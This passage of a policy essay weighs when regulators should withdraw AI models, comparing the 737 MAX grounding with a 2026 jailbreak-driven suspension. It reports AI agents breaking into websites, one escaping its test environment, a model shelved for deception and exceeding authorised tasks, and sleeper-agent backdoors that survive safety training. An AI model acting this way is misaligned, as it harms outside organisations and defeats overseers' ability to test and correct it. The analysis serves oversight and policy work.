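Much of that rise came before the suspension. DeepSeek's share alone grew from under 1% in April to 17% in May, after it released its V4 models, according to Plushcap's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend*. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese open-weight models began to gain share on OpenRouter in March and have since passed half of all use. Low prices probably explain most of this. In June, open-weight models accounted for 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but less than 4% of the spending.

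The July figures fit the insurance explanation better. The open-weight share of spending more than doubled to 8.6%, mainly because customers moved some of their demanding work from closed models to Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. But GLM 5.2 became available through Vercel four days after the suspension began, and Kimi K3 came out a month later, so better products might have produced the same rise without any government order.

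Vercel also found that Fable 5's daily traffic returned almost exactly to its earlier level in July, although nine in ten of the teams using it were new. The proportion of new teams doesn't show how many of the original teams stayed away, because it would be the same if all of them had come back and nine times as many new teams had joined.

These figures also include customers who could still be cut off. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) explains that the shares count four companies that publish weights and serve their own models. A customer that sends requests to DeepSeek's servers is using a hosted model, and DeepSeek could cut it off just as Anthropic cut off its users in June, but the customer could then move to another host or run the weights itself. Companies that already run their own copies don't appear in the gateway's traffic.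 Tunguz notes that OpenRouter's data also leave out requests sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The suspension may well have sped up a move that low prices had started, but the available data can't show by how much.

A company can cope more easily with losing its hosted model if it has a tested open-weight fallback, and a regulator may be more willing to order a withdrawal if hospitals have such fallbacks. The company can also switch off its own copy of the fallback if it proves faulty. Installing a model that is already public adds little danger, but strong demand for open-weight models gives developers a reason to publish more capable ones. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that signed an open letter in July supporting open-weight models. Anthropic was the only major AI lab that had not signed, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable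 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026).

The exchange looks reasonable as long as open-weight models lag by several months and their faults mainly harm the people who run them. It would look much worse if a popular fallback model could help someone make a pandemic virus. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could make this possible quickly, while defences would take years to put in place.

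## What evidence would start a withdrawal, and what would end it

Even if a withdrawal order could reach every copy of a model, a regulator would first have to decide that the evidence justified the order. The FAA was late to ground the 737 MAX, acting three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first. For the last 100 of those days, it had its own engineers' forecast of about 15 more crashes.

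### The FAA's forecast after the Lion Air crash

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to make sure pilots knew how to recover if the stabiliser wrongly pushed the nose down. The directive did not mention MCAS, as FlightGlobal points out. On 3 December the agency's engineers completed an estimate that, if Boeing never changed the system, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its life, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* puts the predicted deaths at more than 2,900 over 30 years.

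The engineers used a standard FAA method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). As the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains, it multiplies three numbers:

expected deaths = number of failures × chance that a failure causes a crash × deaths per crash

Engineers estimate the number of future failures by multiplying the fleet's remaining flight hours by the failure rate per hour. A design error is present on every flight, so a draft revision of the FAA's *TARAM Handbook* advises them to count some other event that leads to the crash. For MCAS, that would be a false sensor reading of a steep angle.

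The FAA assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a sensor failure, so the forecast of 15.4 crashes implies about 1,540 sensor failures. The engineers also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 on the aircraft.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of crew failure. With a rate of one crew in ten, the same calculation would have given 154 crashes. The House Transportation Committee thought the assumed rate of one in 100 was far too optimistic, because one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the outcome "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA lacked good data on how pilots react to abnormal situations, according to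 HSToday.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it expected Boeing to repair MCAS by July 2019. Its administrator later said the agency's analysis was meant to show how quickly it should require the repair. By a rough calculation, assuming each aircraft carried the same risk in every year of its life, the forecast implied a 2 to 3% chance that a MAX would crash before July, and four to five expected deaths. This helps explain why officials left the aircraft in service despite forecasting 15 crashes.

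Even that risk would be too high under the FAA's draft handbook, which dates from after the crashes. The handbook allows at most three expected deaths while a repair is under way, or one if the repair is meant to prevent a second catastrophic accident.

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes. In February 2019 the FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, briefed two committee leaders on the Lion Air accident, and the agency described it to them as a "one-off".

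### What changed on 13 March 2019

After the Ethiopian crash, individual FAA engineers in Seattle recommended grounding the MAX while investigators worked. One made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what the agency's guidelines allowed. An official said this suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, according to MarketBeat (2023). The December forecast, made before the Ethiopian crash, had implied a chance of under 1% over 60 days.

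FAA officials told the inspector general that they had wanted more detailed data before deciding whether to ground the plane. AVweb reports that the agency received preliminary flight data on 11 March but had trouble using it. The FAA told FlightGlobal that a further risk analysis, completed on 12 March, supported the grounding. Yet that evening its acting head, Dan Elwell, announced that the agency had found no basis for grounding the plane.

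On the morning of 13 March, Boeing called Bahrami with the wreckage and flight-path evidence that changed the FAA's position. A recovered part showed that the Ethiopian aircraft's flaps had been retracted, and MCAS works only when flaps are retracted. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and told him they had to ground the fleet.

Three more days of flying carried about a 1.4% chance of another crash at the rate the engineer estimated, and less once other countries had grounded most of the fleet. The delay after Lion Air was much more dangerous. The inspector general found that the FAA had followed its usual process for assessing risk, but that the process relied heavily on engineers' judgement. The first of seven recommendations was that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as a grounding.

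### How the MAX came back

The March 2019 order gave no date for the MAX's return. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists the steps that eventually led to it:

1. Boeing redesigned the flight-control software so that it used both of the aircraft's flight-control computers at once. The FAA tested how it handled failures, audited how Boeing had developed it, and flew the changed aircraft in the summer of 2020.
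2. Crews from four airlines took part in tests of pilots' workload. Regulators from the United States, Brazil, Canada and Europe then tried out the proposed training on pilots with varied experience of the MAX, and the FAA set new minimum requirements.
3. Airlines had to modify each existing aircraft before it flew again. FAA staff would inspect every newly built one in person before certifying it.
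4. Experts from NASA, the US Air Force and elsewhere, none of whom had worked on the original approval, reviewed Boeing's changes. A separate panel, with members from nine foreign aviation authorities, examined how the FAA had approved the aircraft in the first place.

The FAA also stopped delegating compliance checks on the changed design to Boeing. Foreign regulators kept control of their own countries' aircraft, but the FAA could bar a foreign MAX from US airspace if its home country did not require the new design or something equally safe.

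The long review turned up faults unrelated to the crashes. New software had worked in simulators, but in January 2020 it kept the computers on a test aircraft from starting. In April Boeing disclosed two more software problems, one of which could have moved the stabiliser without a command. Electrical wires ran too close together in about 12 places, and the FAA refused Boeing's request to leave them that way. Boeing also found rags, tools and other debris in about half of the stored aircraft it inspected. A regulator that had checked only the MCAS repair might have missed most of these faults.

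Parts of this review would be easier for a hosted AI model. The developer can repair one file instead of hundreds of aircraft, and several governments already have testing bodies that could work together as the four aviation regulators did. But the FAA could compare Boeing's design with detailed regulations, and nobody has written equivalent rules for how an AI model must behave. Even such rules would not guarantee safety, since a draft FAA review in February 2019 found no breach of the regulations in Boeing's work on MCAS.

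### The evidence about AI models so far

A plane crash is hard to hide, but an AI model's misbehaviour may be recorded only in its developer's logs. In September 2026 two incidents from the previous May became public. In one, OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 messages on the wiki in Graz, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used the wiki. On 11 September researchers published an account of the other incident, an attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a site that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language.

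The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). It would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the incident weeks before confirming it publicly. OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be to qualify.

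In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about two other incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

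There is no publicly known order to withdraw or restrict a model over any of these incidents. The clearest limit was one Anthropic adopted voluntarily in October, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

The US government acted much faster in June than the Commission did, and on weaker public evidence. It had a report of one bypass, which it did not publish, and Fable 5 was offline a day after Amazon's warning. The Commission knew of agents that had broken into other organisations, and it responded by asking questions. The two governments had different powers and relationships with the companies, so the contrast doesn't prove that either applied a consistent standard.

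A withdrawal might also have done little about an agent that escaped from a test, because taking a model off the market does not stop its developer from testing it. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such cases (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), and lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

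After the June suspension, Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale that would score each one on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

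By Anthropic's account, other public models could find the same flaws, so Amazon's bypass would score low on at least the first point. A developer has an interest in a scale that produces low scores, so an independent body should do the scoring. The scale also covers only people misusing a model, so it would not help a regulator judge agents that break into a website without being asked to.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

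Test results alone were enough to stop a model that nobody yet depended on. In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It had reportedly been more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

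OpenAI lost some time and revenue, but no hospital or company had to change its software. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the same results had appeared after a year of heavy use, OpenAI would have faced far more pressure to keep the model running while it looked for a fix.

### Two kinds of error

A regulator can make two mistakes. It can withdraw a sound model, which needlessly disrupts its users, or it can keep a dangerous one in service. Demanding more evidence before a withdrawal makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common.

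Suppose the probability that a model is dangerous is p, the harm it would do if it were dangerous and stayed in use is H, and a withdrawal costs C. Keeping the model has an expected cost of p × H, while withdrawing it costs C whether or not the danger is real. A withdrawal is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C / H

The figures below are invented. The harm is fixed at $10 billion, while the cost of a withdrawal rises as more work depends on the model.

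| Time since release | Cost of a withdrawal | Probability of danger needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| One week | $50 million | 0.5% |
| One year | $1 billion | 10% |
| Five years | $6 billion | 60% |
| Ten years, with no substitutes left | $12 billion | No probability is high enough |

In the first week, a credible report of a fault might be enough to start a withdrawal. After five years, the regulator would need to think the model more likely dangerous than not, and after ten it would leave the model running even if it were certain the model was dangerous. People who worry about dependence on AI fear this situation.

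But the required probability doesn't always rise with dependence, because the harm may grow too. If a model gives bad medical advice, twice as many users means roughly twice as much harm, so C / H may hardly change. The probability does rise when the danger comes from a few attackers, because the harm they can do depends little on how many honest customers the model has. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, H might be $10 trillion, so a probability of 0.06% would justify even the $6 billion withdrawal.

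Preparation also reduces the evidence needed to start a withdrawal. If tested fallbacks halved the five-year cost to $3 billion, the required probability would fall from 60% to 30%.

A partial restriction often makes more sense than full withdrawal or no action. If a filter cost users $200 million in blocked work and prevented 80% of the harm, then with the one-year figures it would be the cheapest choice when the probability of danger is between 2.5% and 40%. Full withdrawal would be cheapest only above 40%. By this reasoning, a new filter without a suspension might have been the better response to Amazon's report, if Anthropic could build one quickly.

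The hardest part is estimating p. The FAA had decades of accident data and a standard method, and its estimate still rose at least thirtyfold after one more crash. The National Academies warn that when the plausible range of a risk includes values above and below the limit, the analysis can't settle the decision. Estimates for an AI model would usually be even less certain. A regulator in that position could immediately impose a restriction that causes little disruption and set a short deadline for better evidence. The FAA could have done this in December 2018 by limiting new deliveries.

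### How anyone could show that a model is fixed

The repair that ended the Fable 5 suspension was comparatively easy to check because Amazon had described a particular technique. Testers could try it repeatedly and count how often the new classifier blocked it, without having to work out why the model itself had complied.

Blocking over 99% of attempts might still not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Anthropic answered that the few responses that got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. That argument depends on the harm being small, and it would not be good enough for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

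A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, is much harder to clear. It might deceive users in one setting and break into a server in another, so blocking one behaviour would prove little about the rest. Developers can run many varied tests, but they need an enormous number to detect rare faults. If a model completes n independent tests without a fault, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that fewer than one job in a million goes wrong would therefore take about three million faultless tests. If the model handled ten million jobs a day, that rate could still mean up to ten failures a day on average.

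The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts that had provoked a similar hidden behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests while the fault remained. Passing the tests a developer used for the repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked. The experiment doesn't show how often such faults arise naturally, because the researchers planted these on purpose.

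Stronger evidence would begin with reproducing the original fault. If engineers can't do that, they can't tell whether their repair made any difference. They should then find the cause, as OpenAI did when it traced GPT-4o's flattery to particular training signals, and show that removing it removes the fault. Outside testers would need their own tests, which the developer had never seen or trained against, and should also have access to the model's internal workings and to logs from the original incident. A hidden fault could still remain, but a faulty model would have to pass several quite different checks, by luck or by deception, to go undetected.

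The MAX's software failed on a real aircraft after passing in simulators, so a model withdrawn for misalignment should return in stages. It could start with low-risk work, without permission to change outside systems, while people check a sample of its jobs. The regulator should decide in advance how many serious failures would take the model offline again, because the developer and its customers will be eager to have it back.

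Sometimes replacing the model will be easier than proving it is safe. OpenAI moved from GPT-6.1 Astra to a successor within about two months, whereas Boeing could hardly have designed a new aircraft in the 20 months of the grounding. A replacement model still has to pass the same tests, especially if the developer built it from the faulty model or trained it the same way.
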